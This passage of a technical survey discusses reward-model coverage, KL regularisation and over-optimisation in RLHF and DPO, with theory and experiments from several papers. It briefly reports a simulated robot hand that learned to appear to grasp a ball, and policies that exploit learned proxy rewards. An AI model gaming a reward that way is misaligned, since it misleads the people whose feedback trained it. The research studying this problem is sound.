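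A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some positive probability, so the zero in the counterexample is an idealisation. Limiting the learned reward restricts how much the policy can favour a response, but this is only useful if the range of rewards is small compared with β. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reward model wrongly gives y₃ the maximum and the other responses the minimum. With β = 1, the policy produces y₃ at most about seven times as often as the reference policy does. With β = 0.1, it can produce y₃ nearly e²⁰, or 485 million, times as often. A response that the reference policy produces once in a billion samples, too rarely to appear in any realistic dataset, would then make up about a third of the output.

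The local coverage coefficient can also be almost as large as the global one. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, ε is 40. If the reference policy gives some text a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is ordinary for a paragraph, C_glo is at least 10⁵⁰. A policy could write that text 35% of the time and still have a KL divergence below 40, so C_ε is at least 3.5 × 10⁴⁹. Song and colleagues recognise that a limited KL divergence allows enormous ratios, and they assume that C_ε is reasonably small. Applying the formula for the trained policy directly would give a ratio of at most e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is far smaller but still too large for a useful guarantee.

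The separation between DPO and RLHF also depends less on the reward model than on whether training checks the responses that the policy writes. Song and colleagues prove that DPO gets the same guarantee as RLHF if the developer considers only policies whose KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. A developer can approximate this restriction by adding a KL penalty to DPO and estimating it on the policy's own samples, which requires no new votes. Song and colleagues tested this hybrid method on language models.

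Moving probability to unseen responses is sometimes right. In another example from Song and colleagues, the reward is linear and the features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃. If raters prefer y₂ to y₁ by some margin, y₃ must be better than y₂ by the same margin, so a policy is right to favour y₃. This conclusion depends on the reward really being linear.

### When a greedy estimate is enough

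Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot get a meaningful guarantee from data that cover only the best policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues seem to prove the opposite in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025). In their analysis, a developer fits a reward by maximum likelihood and computes the best KL-penalised policy for it, without pessimism. The number of offline comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalised value grows only as 1/ε. They assume single-policy coverage, which in this literature usually means that the data must cover the optimal policy but need not cover every other policy.

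This is possible because the KL penalty keeps all the candidate policies similar. Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β and assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every policy that is optimal for some such reward then satisfies

e^(−η) ≤ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ≤ e^η

for every response. No two candidates can therefore differ in any probability by a factor of more than e^(2η). If the data cover the optimal policy with a largest ratio of C, they cover every other candidate with a ratio of at most e^(2η) · C. Covering one policy is enough to cover any policy that the training might produce, so the developer doesn't need pessimism to protect against overrating it.

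The fast rate comes from the shape of the penalised objective. For any policy π, the loss relative to the best policy π* is exactly

β · KL( π ‖ π* )

and when the reward errors are small compared with β, this is roughly their variance under π* divided by 2β. Halving the errors, which takes four times as much data, therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. Without the penalty, a small error can change which response the policy always writes, and the guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to the error. In that case the required data grow as 1/ε².

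The result is compatible with Zhu's theorem because the two papers mean different things by a "greedy" policy. Zhu's greedy policy always outputs the top-scoring response. In Wu's paper, "greedy" means using the estimated reward without adjustment, and the resulting policy still produces a mix of responses.

The penalty alone would not prevent the greedy policy from failing in Zhu's four-response example. Suppose the reference policy writes all four responses equally often and β = 1. The best penalised policy then includes a made-up reference 27% of the time. If the single informative vote is misleading, the greedy policy includes one about 80% of the time and loses about 0.6 points of penalised value, however large n is. The guarantee from Wu and colleagues excludes this dataset. The best penalised policy writes all four responses, so the data must cover the difference between responses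 with and without a made-up reference. Because only one vote bears on that difference, an error in its weight adds less and less to the average error on the data as n grows, but affects the policy just as much. The coverage coefficient therefore grows without limit.

The conflict with Song's conjecture is mostly about constants. Wu and colleagues' bound for the online version of their algorithm contains the factor e^η, where η = 1/β. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. A bound with such a large factor can have the right rate and still be too loose to be useful for a dataset of realistic size. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit and the argument for pessimism applies again. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the greedy approach performed about as well as more elaborate methods, which suggests that the constants overstate the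 risk in at least some problems.

### A bound with an explicit reward-shift term

The results above compare the trained policy with the best one. A developer may also want to know how far the score measured in training is from the policy's true value. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, divide this gap into three parts:

gap ≤ sampling error + reward-shift error + KL clipping error

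Sampling error arises because the developer measures the score on a limited number of prompts and responses. Clipping error arises because training code often caps the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy at some threshold τ, to stop rare extreme values from destabilising training. Reward-shift error arises because the reward model learned from one distribution of prompts and responses and now scores another. Their Lemma 5 bounds it by

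C(θ) · √L, where C(θ) = √( 1 + χ²( D_θ ‖ D_train ) )

Here L is the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution D_train, which may combine responses from several earlier models. D_θ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy, and the χ² divergence measures how much it differs from D_train. C(θ) is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, extended to include prompts, and the proof uses the same change of measure.

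Tang and colleagues then show that C(θ) is at most the product of a coefficient for prompts and a coefficient for responses on the worst prompt. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the preference data are medical, but half the users' prompts are. The prompt coefficient is then 1.7. Suppose also that one response made up 1% of the data for the worst prompt, but the policy writes it half the time and keeps the other responses in their old proportions. The response coefficient is then 5.0. Together, these coefficients allow a typical reward error of 0.1 on the training distribution to grow to 0.84. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.84 is nearly useless.

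The coefficient can also be very large when the KL divergence is small, because it depends on squared ratios and the KL divergence depends on their logarithms. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its output on a response that the reference policy produces once in a trillion samples, and keeps all other responses in the same proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, but the coefficient is about 10,000. The bound greatly exaggerates the harm here, because with rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong score on 1% of the output can change the average by at most 0.01. A large coefficient is more worrying when much of the output consists of poorly covered responses.

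A developer can't calculate the reward-shift bound from preference data alone, because L measures the error in absolute rewards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise labels usually don't reveal L. The sampling error is easier to calculate and to reduce. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, their bound on this error is 0.044 at 95% confidence. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve this bound, but the reward-shift bound in the medical example would stay at 0.84.

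## Experiments on reward-model accuracy outside the training responses

The theory describes worst cases, and only experiments can show how close real reward models come to them. These experiments need correct scores or preferences for responses outside the training data. Some researchers define the true reward function themselves, so they can compute the correct score for any response. Others use real preference data and test the reward model on pairs from a different source.

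### Connectivity when the true reward is known

Pukdee and colleagues created 16 items, each a random vector of 128 numbers, and used every item both as a prompt and as a response. A two-layer neural network defined the true reward, which lay between −1 and 1. They generated comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, trained a second network on them, and measured its accuracy with all pairs of items weighted equally. The second network had the same architecture as the first, so it could represent the true reward exactly.

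Pukdee and colleagues then changed which responses appeared in the data while keeping the true reward fixed. They drew the losing response in each pair from a distribution proportional to exp( α · r* ), with α between −16 and 16. With α = 16, a response whose true reward is half a point higher than another's appears as a loser nearly 3,000 times as often. To keep the votes consistent with the true reward, the winners must follow the same distribution multiplied by exp( r* ), so they concentrate on the same few responses. The data for α = 16 therefore consist mostly of comparisons among the best responses. The data for α = −16 consist mostly of comparisons among the worst, although the name Pukdee and colleagues give to negative values of α, "easy negatives", suggests pairs of a good response and a bad one.

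Estimated connectivity was highest, at about 4.0, for α = −0.5, where all pairs of responses to a prompt appear almost equally often. It fell to 0.03 for α = −16 and 0.006 for α = 16. Accuracy was reliably poor at low connectivity and sometimes poor even at high connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy at high connectivity to their bound being worst-case, but a worst-case bound would explain the opposite pattern, good accuracy despite low connectivity. Small reward gaps or too few comparisons seem a better explanation.

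The connectivity figures come from a numerical search for two networks that nearly agree on the data and disagree on the test distribution. The search can miss the worst case, so it may overstate connectivity. Across repeated searches, the relative standard deviation was at most about 10% for α between −4 and 4, but 96% for α = −16.

In another experiment, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied the true reward by a factor β and searched for the distribution of losing responses with the highest connectivity. For large β, this distribution gave better accuracy than uniform sampling. For small β, it raised connectivity without improving accuracy, because the reward gaps were too small to learn. The search requires the true reward, so a developer who doesn't know the reward can't run it.

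To test the effect of the gaps between scores directly, they also replaced each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones, 0.125 apart, in the same order. The network then ranked more pairs correctly, especially pairs whose original scores were close, but the advantage shrank as the number of training comparisons grew.

Very large gaps cause a different problem. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), raters choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. One trained model predicts that raters choose A over C 99.99% of the time, and another predicts 98.01%. Both look accurate on the data, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 99.5% chance against B in the first model and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% instead of 99.5%, apparently an arithmetic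 slip.) The predictions for A over C differ by only about two percentage points, but this corresponds to a difference of 5.3 points in reward, all of which carries over to the comparison between A and B.

### Preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry

Pukdee and colleagues also tested what a network learns when no reward function fits the preferences. They picked sets of three responses and shifted some votes so that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A more often than before. Each response gained as much against one opponent as it lost against the other. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore stayed the same, although it no longer matched the true probabilities.

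| Training pairs | Reward error, Bradley-Terry data | Reward error, altered data | Probability error, Bradley-Terry data | Probability error, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The reward error is the root mean squared distance from the best-fitting reward, and the probability error is the mean absolute error in the predicted preferences, in percentage points. With more data, the network approached the same reward with and without the alteration. On the altered data, its predictions were still off by 6.6 points on average after 131,072 comparisons, more than 60 for every pair of responses to every prompt. This agrees with the theorem that fitting finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. But the experiment keeps the comparison distribution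 fixed, and the alteration is designed not to change the best-fitting reward, so the experiment doesn't test the more worrying prediction that the fitted reward changes when the same preferences come with a different mix of responses.

### Four public datasets and one test set

Pukdee and colleagues then calculated connectivity for four public datasets. HH-RLHF contains human choices between responses from Anthropic's assistant. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgements of responses from several language models. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and trained a linear reward on frozen embeddings from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four rewards on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which they had relabelled with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

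| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gave better accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Pukdee and colleagues put down to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best with a large margin and fairly high connectivity. This fits their theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the two factors, and one comparison doesn't fit. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, but its accuracy was no lower. (The difference of 0.8 points in its favour is within the noise.)

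The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the responses. Pukdee and colleagues note that the subjects differ too, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The experiment also measures accuracy as agreement with the Skywork model, which may differ from agreement with people.

The connectivity and margin measurements also need careful interpretation. This experiment defines connectivity so that it is exactly 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's training pairs have a connectivity of only 0.0009 with its own test pairs. Sampling noise is a likely reason, because the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 pairs give a poor estimate of the smallest eigenvalue of such a large matrix. The margins come from the learned rewards, whereas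 the theorem uses the true reward. If the margins are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a margin of 10 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.995%, although the models ranked only 74% to 82% of pairs correctly. The size of the margins may depend more on when training stopped than on how clear the preferences were.

### Responses from other models

Training a whole network instead of a linear layer doesn't remove the problem. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fine-tuned three language models with two to seven billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on others. For Gemma-2B, the smallest, the accuracy of the standard reward model on three of the test sets was:

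| Training data | Arena test | HH-RLHF test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

Arena consists of users' votes from Chatbot Arena. Comparing numbers within a column keeps the difficulty of the test constant. On HH-RLHF pairs, models trained on other data were 12 to 16 points less accurate than one trained on HH-RLHF, and the Arena-trained model did little better than chance. But a change of source doesn't always reduce accuracy. On Arena pairs, training on UltraFeedback worked as well as training on Arena, possibly because UltraFeedback is about fifteen times as large or because its responses come from many models.

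Prompts and annotators also differ between these datasets. Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which only the responses changed. They kept the prompts of the UltraFeedback validation set, generated new responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with a Llama-3-8B model after several rounds of DPO, and had GPT-4 judge them by UltraFeedback's protocol. A developer whose policy has moved away from the preference data faces a similar situation. The test still doesn't completely isolate the effect of unfamiliar responses, because two responses from the same model may be closer in quality, and so harder to rank, than two from different models.

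Newer benchmarks are similarly hard to interpret. *RewardBench 2* (Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert, 2025) uses new prompts collected from people instead of prompts from existing evaluations. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench, a widely used test. The new benchmark is deliberately harder, so unfamiliar data can explain only part of the drop. Scores on the new benchmark correlated highly with how useful the reward models were in best-of-n sampling (generating n responses and keeping the top-scoring one) and in PPO training.

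### Explicit rewards and DPO's implicit reward

Lin and colleagues mainly tested whether the reward implied by a DPO policy generalises as well as a separate, explicit reward model. The implicit reward depends only on the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to a response, so it can rank responses without further training. Averaged over nine combinations of language model and training set, explicit and implicit rewards were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training source, at 76.6% and 76.7%. On pairs from other sources, explicit rewards averaged 66.3% and implicit rewards 63.5%. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the tests on the training source and in over 90% of the tests on other sources.

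Explicit and implicit reward models both lost at least ten points of accuracy on data from outside their training source, although differences in difficulty between the test sets may explain some of this drop. The choice between explicit and implicit rewards made a much smaller difference, about three points on average, and explicit rewards were not always more accurate. The implicit reward of a Gemma-2B model trained on Arena was about one point more accurate than the explicit one on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, another chat dataset.

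Lin and colleagues found that the gap affected training. They used each kind of reward to label new responses from a Gemma-2B policy, then trained the policy further on those labels with DPO. After two rounds, its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

The two kinds of reward can use the same language model, data and loss, so the gap needs an explanation. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) rule out a popular explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must also learn to write good responses. They trained both kinds to recognise routes that visit every node of a graph exactly once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, although the model behind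 the implicit reward couldn't generate a single correct route.

One proposed explanation is that implicit rewards, such as DPO's, depend more on a response's exact words than explicit reward models do. An explicit reward model adds a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the text. If two responses have similar representations, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. DPO raises the probability of the particular tokens in the chosen response. Other tokens that could have appeared in the same places lose probability, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward.

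Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for single-token responses, with the internal representations frozen. The loss depends only on the model's raw scores for the chosen and rejected tokens, so training never changes the raw score of any other token. The implicit rewards of two unseen tokens therefore stay equal, and accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good tokens from bad ones.

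In a test with longer responses, both kinds of reward were trained to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance, so it systematically preferred disagreement when the wording was new. Training on only eight answers makes this a much harsher test than a real dataset would be, but it shows that a reward can rank familiar wording perfectly and still reverse the ranking on new wording.

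Razin and colleagues then trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback. When they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, the explicit rewards lost accuracy but usually still did better than the implicit ones. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well or better. Lin and colleagues' results were mixed. Their Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of RewardBench with an explicit reward and 71.7% with an implicit one. With Arena as the training data, the explicit reward scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. A clear mechanism explains the advantage of explicit rewards on reworded responses, but neither kind is consistently more accurate on new subjects.

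### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

Good accuracy on held-out pairs does not guarantee a good policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives examples from simulated control tasks, including one in which a robot scratches a person's itch. In that task, the learned reward was fitted to 52,326 different comparisons and was about as accurate on held-out pairs as on the training pairs. Policies trained on it scored very poorly on the true reward. They still scored higher on the learned reward than policies trained on the true reward did, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the reinforcement learning.

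In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learned reward still works when used to train a new policy. A policy called the sampler collected behaviour for comparison while it trained on the reward learned so far. After the last round, they froze the reward and used it to train a second policy, the relearner, from random initial settings. If the reward captures the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

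In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues fitted each reward to 2,000 comparisons but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of collection. Increasing its total training from one million steps to as many as eight million made the sampler better and the relearner worse. The dataset from an eight-million-step run contained mostly successful behaviour, while the dataset from a one-million-step run covered the whole range from bad to good. They suggest that a reward learned from successful behaviour poorly guides a new policy, which starts out behaving badly. They didn't test this by changing the dataset alone, and in a simple grid world, training the sampler longer did not hurt the relearner.

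The cause was easier to see in another grid world, which had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner room. Samplers rarely left that room, so the data included little from the outer one, and the learned reward sometimes had high values there by accident. Many relearners did much worse than their samplers, and some earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward networks, the accidental high values shrank and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance barely changed, so testing only the sampler would not have revealed the difference.

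The comparisons in these experiments were on-policy for the sampler but off-policy for the relearner. The same mismatch occurs when a developer downloads a finished reward model and trains a different language model on it. The tasks are far simpler than writing text, though, and a language model doesn't start from random behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends checking a trained policy with independent tests as well as with the reward model used in training.

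### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model optimises a learned reward. Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised the proxy score, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

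The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: R = d · ( a − b · log d )

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

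With larger proxy models, the gold score fell later and less steeply. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

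The decline in gold score is the best evidence here that unfamiliar responses matter. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses with higher proxy scores would then raise the gold score half as fast as the proxy score, but never lower it. Because the gold score did fall, either the noise must behave differently or the relation between proxy and gold must change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be responses outside the proxy's training distribution, but this is an interpretation because they never varied the source of the compared responses. All of those responses came from the starting policy, so the curves show that over-optimisation can happen even when the reference policy generated the data.

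*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

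### What a synthetic true reward can show

When researchers define the true reward themselves, they can score every response, including those no rater would ever see, and change the data without changing the true preferences. This let Pukdee and colleagues vary connectivity alone, and let Gao and colleagues evaluate thousands of responses far from the starting policy. Noisy or careless raters can't explain a failure under these conditions, so such experiments can show that poor coverage is enough to cause one.

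These experiments can't show how often a limited distribution of compared responses causes failures with human preferences. Pukdee and colleagues' network has the same form as the true reward, but nobody knows whether any network class contains a reward that describes people's judgements. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models are both GPT-3 models with an added output layer, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. Gao and colleagues say their results might not carry over because of correlation between reward models. Their gold model's preferences are also always consistent, whereas human raters often disagree.

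The gold reward is a reward model fitted to a limited set of human comparisons, so it also extrapolates on the responses of a heavily optimised policy. A fall in the gold score could be partly due to the gold model's errors, and people could see a decline in quality even when the score is stable. The human ratings in the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues support the general pattern, but they don't confirm the formulas or the position of the peak.

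A synthetic reward also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. In that case, a reward model could predict the raters' choices correctly on every response and still train the wrong behaviour.

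## Experiments that compare fixed responses with the policy's own

Methods such as DPO train a policy on the fixed responses in a preference dataset, while methods such as PPO train it on responses it writes during training. If an offline dataset limits a policy because it lacks the responses the policy now writes, training on those responses should help. It usually does, but researchers disagree about why. Their experiments measure the quality of the final policy, not the accuracy of the reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of coverage.

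### New responses and new labels

In on-policy training, a developer can score the policy's new responses with a reward model fitted to old comparisons, but this adds no information about the reward. To add information, the developer has to collect new preferences between those responses.

Suppose again that raters have compared only summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the policy starts writing 60-word ones. Having raters compare a hundred pairs of 40-word and 60-word summaries would give a fair idea of whether readers like the longer ones. Scoring a million 60-word summaries with the old reward model would not show this.

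In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring new responses with a learned reward model adds no information about preferences. They base this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of data can add information about its source. They add that a developer with a reward model could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from it. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) classify PPO with a learned reward as offline reinforcement learning, even though the policy keeps generating new responses. If a policy trained this way beats one trained on the fixed responses, it must do so by making better use of the same preferences.

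Changing where the responses come from can also change what the labels mean. *DCRM* (2025) sorts DPO datasets by the source of their responses and how they are labeled. In some datasets, a reward model ranks two responses from the same language model. In others, the two responses come from different models, and the one from the supposedly stronger model is always labeled the winner, whether or not it is better.

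### When the best responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues asked when on-policy sampling helps. They began with an artificial task in which the prompt is one token, the response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward is the average of a known score for each token. The high-scoring tokens are ones the reference policy rarely generates in one version of the task, and roughly the ones it generates most often in the other.

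Researchers trained policies by sampling several responses and imitating the best, and varied how many responses they collected before sampling again from the updated policy. With larger batches, more of the training used responses from an outdated policy. Small, fresh batches worked better whether or not the best tokens were already common, but outdated responses did much less harm when they were. The training used the exact reward, so fresh samples helped by letting the policy find good responses faster, not by supplying missing comparisons.

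The next experiments used language models and a reward model learned from preferences. The true reward depended only on the length of the response, so the team could check the policy against it:

- In Min Length, shorter is always better, and the reference policy rarely writes very short responses.
- In Mode Length, the best length is 203, the average in the dataset.
- In Skew Length, shorter is again better, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are cut to a random, usually short length.

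With PPO, fresher batches led to shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length and made almost no difference in Mode Length. The gap in learned reward between fresh and outdated batches was much larger in Skew Length than in Min Length.

These tasks are easy for a reward model. In Min Length, the policy moves towards lengths that are rare under the reference policy, but the trend in the data continues down to zero, so simple extrapolation gives the right answer. In the summariser example, where readers dislike very long summaries, the same training would lead the policy to bad responses faster. In Skew Length, the best responses become more common in the data, while the data become less like the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, in which the best responses are close to the reference policy but the preference data are far from it.

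Tajwar and colleagues found the same main result on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, where they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Two training algorithms reached a higher gold reward with fresher responses. But the responses don't have to be perfectly fresh. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, while imitating the best responses improved with two updates and got worse with many more. They attribute the difference to a mechanism in PPO that ignores responses on which the policy has already changed too much.

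Another experiment applied the DPO loss to the policy's own responses, with the learned reward model choosing the winners. In the two settings where shorter responses were better, this beat both offline DPO and PPO. In the Mode Length setting, all the methods did about equally well.

### The same responses in a different order

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to find the cause of the on-policy advantage by ruling out explanations one at a time. (This is a different team from Tang, Chen and He, who proved the reward-shift bound.) For each of four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, they trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters and used it to relabel all the pairs.

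The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. Both methods used the identity preference optimisation loss and started from the same fine-tuned model. The online method therefore added new responses but no new gold labels.

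Tang and colleagues measured how often the gold model preferred each policy's responses to those of a strong fixed policy. Both the online and offline methods over-optimised, with win rates that rose and then fell. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online method generally did better. Its peak was higher on all four datasets, though by less on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. They pooled results from many training settings for the offline method but used a single setting for the online one, so an unequal search for good settings is unlikely to explain the online method's advantage.

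One possible explanation is that the online method trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch of responses and labels from an online run. Training a new policy on these batches in their original order reproduced the run. They then shuffled the batches, which kept the responses and labels the same but mixed early ones with late ones. A little shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made performance much worse, leaving the policies little better than those trained on the original offline pairs.

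This is good evidence that the set of responses alone does not explain the gap in these runs, but there were exceptions. Training on the shuffled data came close to matching the online method on Chatbot Arena, and it matched quite well with a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winning response. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed substantially on two of the three tasks they tested, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly. Order may therefore matter less for the much larger models that developers train now.

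The shuffling test also leaves the preference model unchanged. It doesn't vary the gold-labelled pairs or how well they represent the final policy's responses, so it can't show whether better coverage in those pairs would have produced a better policy. Better coverage might have helped, since the preference model agreed with the gold model less often as the online policy moved away from the original responses.

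### Better responses, worse training data

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the offline data were too low in quality. They took the final policies from the online runs, sampled two new responses to each prompt, and had the gold model pick the better one. This changes both the responses and the labels, and the new labels add information about the gold preferences. Offline training on these pairs still improved the starting policy only slightly and left it performing far worse than the policy that had written the responses.

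A dataset that compares good responses with other good responses therefore contains little information about the mistakes a weaker policy currently makes. McKinney's relearners had a similar problem, because the comparisons came mostly from a sampler that already did the task well.

Two further datasets support the same conclusion. One paired responses from the starting policy with responses from an online policy after 800 steps. The other paired responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. Both contain pairs in which one response is clearly better, but only the dataset with responses from the starting policy gave good results. That dataset was still not clearly better than the original pairs, which also resembled the starting policy's responses because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on them.

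Tang and colleagues conclude that neither coverage nor quality by itself explains the online advantage, and that on-policy sampling is essential. By "coverage" they mean the diversity of the training responses. In the theory, coverage depends on which policy the data are supposed to represent. In that sense, their finding that data should resemble the starting policy is also about coverage, though of the starting policy rather than the best one.

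They also compared how well the policies rank responses with how well they write them. The offline policies ranked about 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ranked slightly less than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A developer choosing between these policies by their accuracy on offline pairs would often have chosen the worse one.

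### Samples with no labels at all

HyPO, from Song and colleagues, combines DPO with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. These responses are unlabelled, so any improvement over DPO comes from controlling how far the policy moves, which is where DPO is weak according to their coverage theorems.

On the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, they found:

| Policy size | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
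|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. For the smaller policy, both methods' win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. When Song and colleagues trained the larger policy for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did.

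The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with only its last four layers trained. Its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, its average was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

This result is some of the most direct support for a coverage explanation, because the new samples contain no information about which responses are better. But unlike Tang's experiments, it doesn't compare policies at equal KL divergence, so stopping DPO earlier or giving it a stronger penalty might have produced some of the same gain. HyPO's win rate also remained below published results for PPO on the same task, so drift probably doesn't explain the whole difference between offline and online training.

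### A proof that the two methods agree

Swamy and colleagues start from a result that makes the online advantage look puzzling. Every policy π implies a reward, which for one response is log π(y | x), the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that some policy in the class implies, and no others. For the moment, suppose also that there is no reference policy, so the developer maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The argument then takes three steps:

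1. An offline method picks the policy π̂ whose implied reward gives the recorded preferences the highest probability.
2. The reward model minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it learns r̂ = log π̂.
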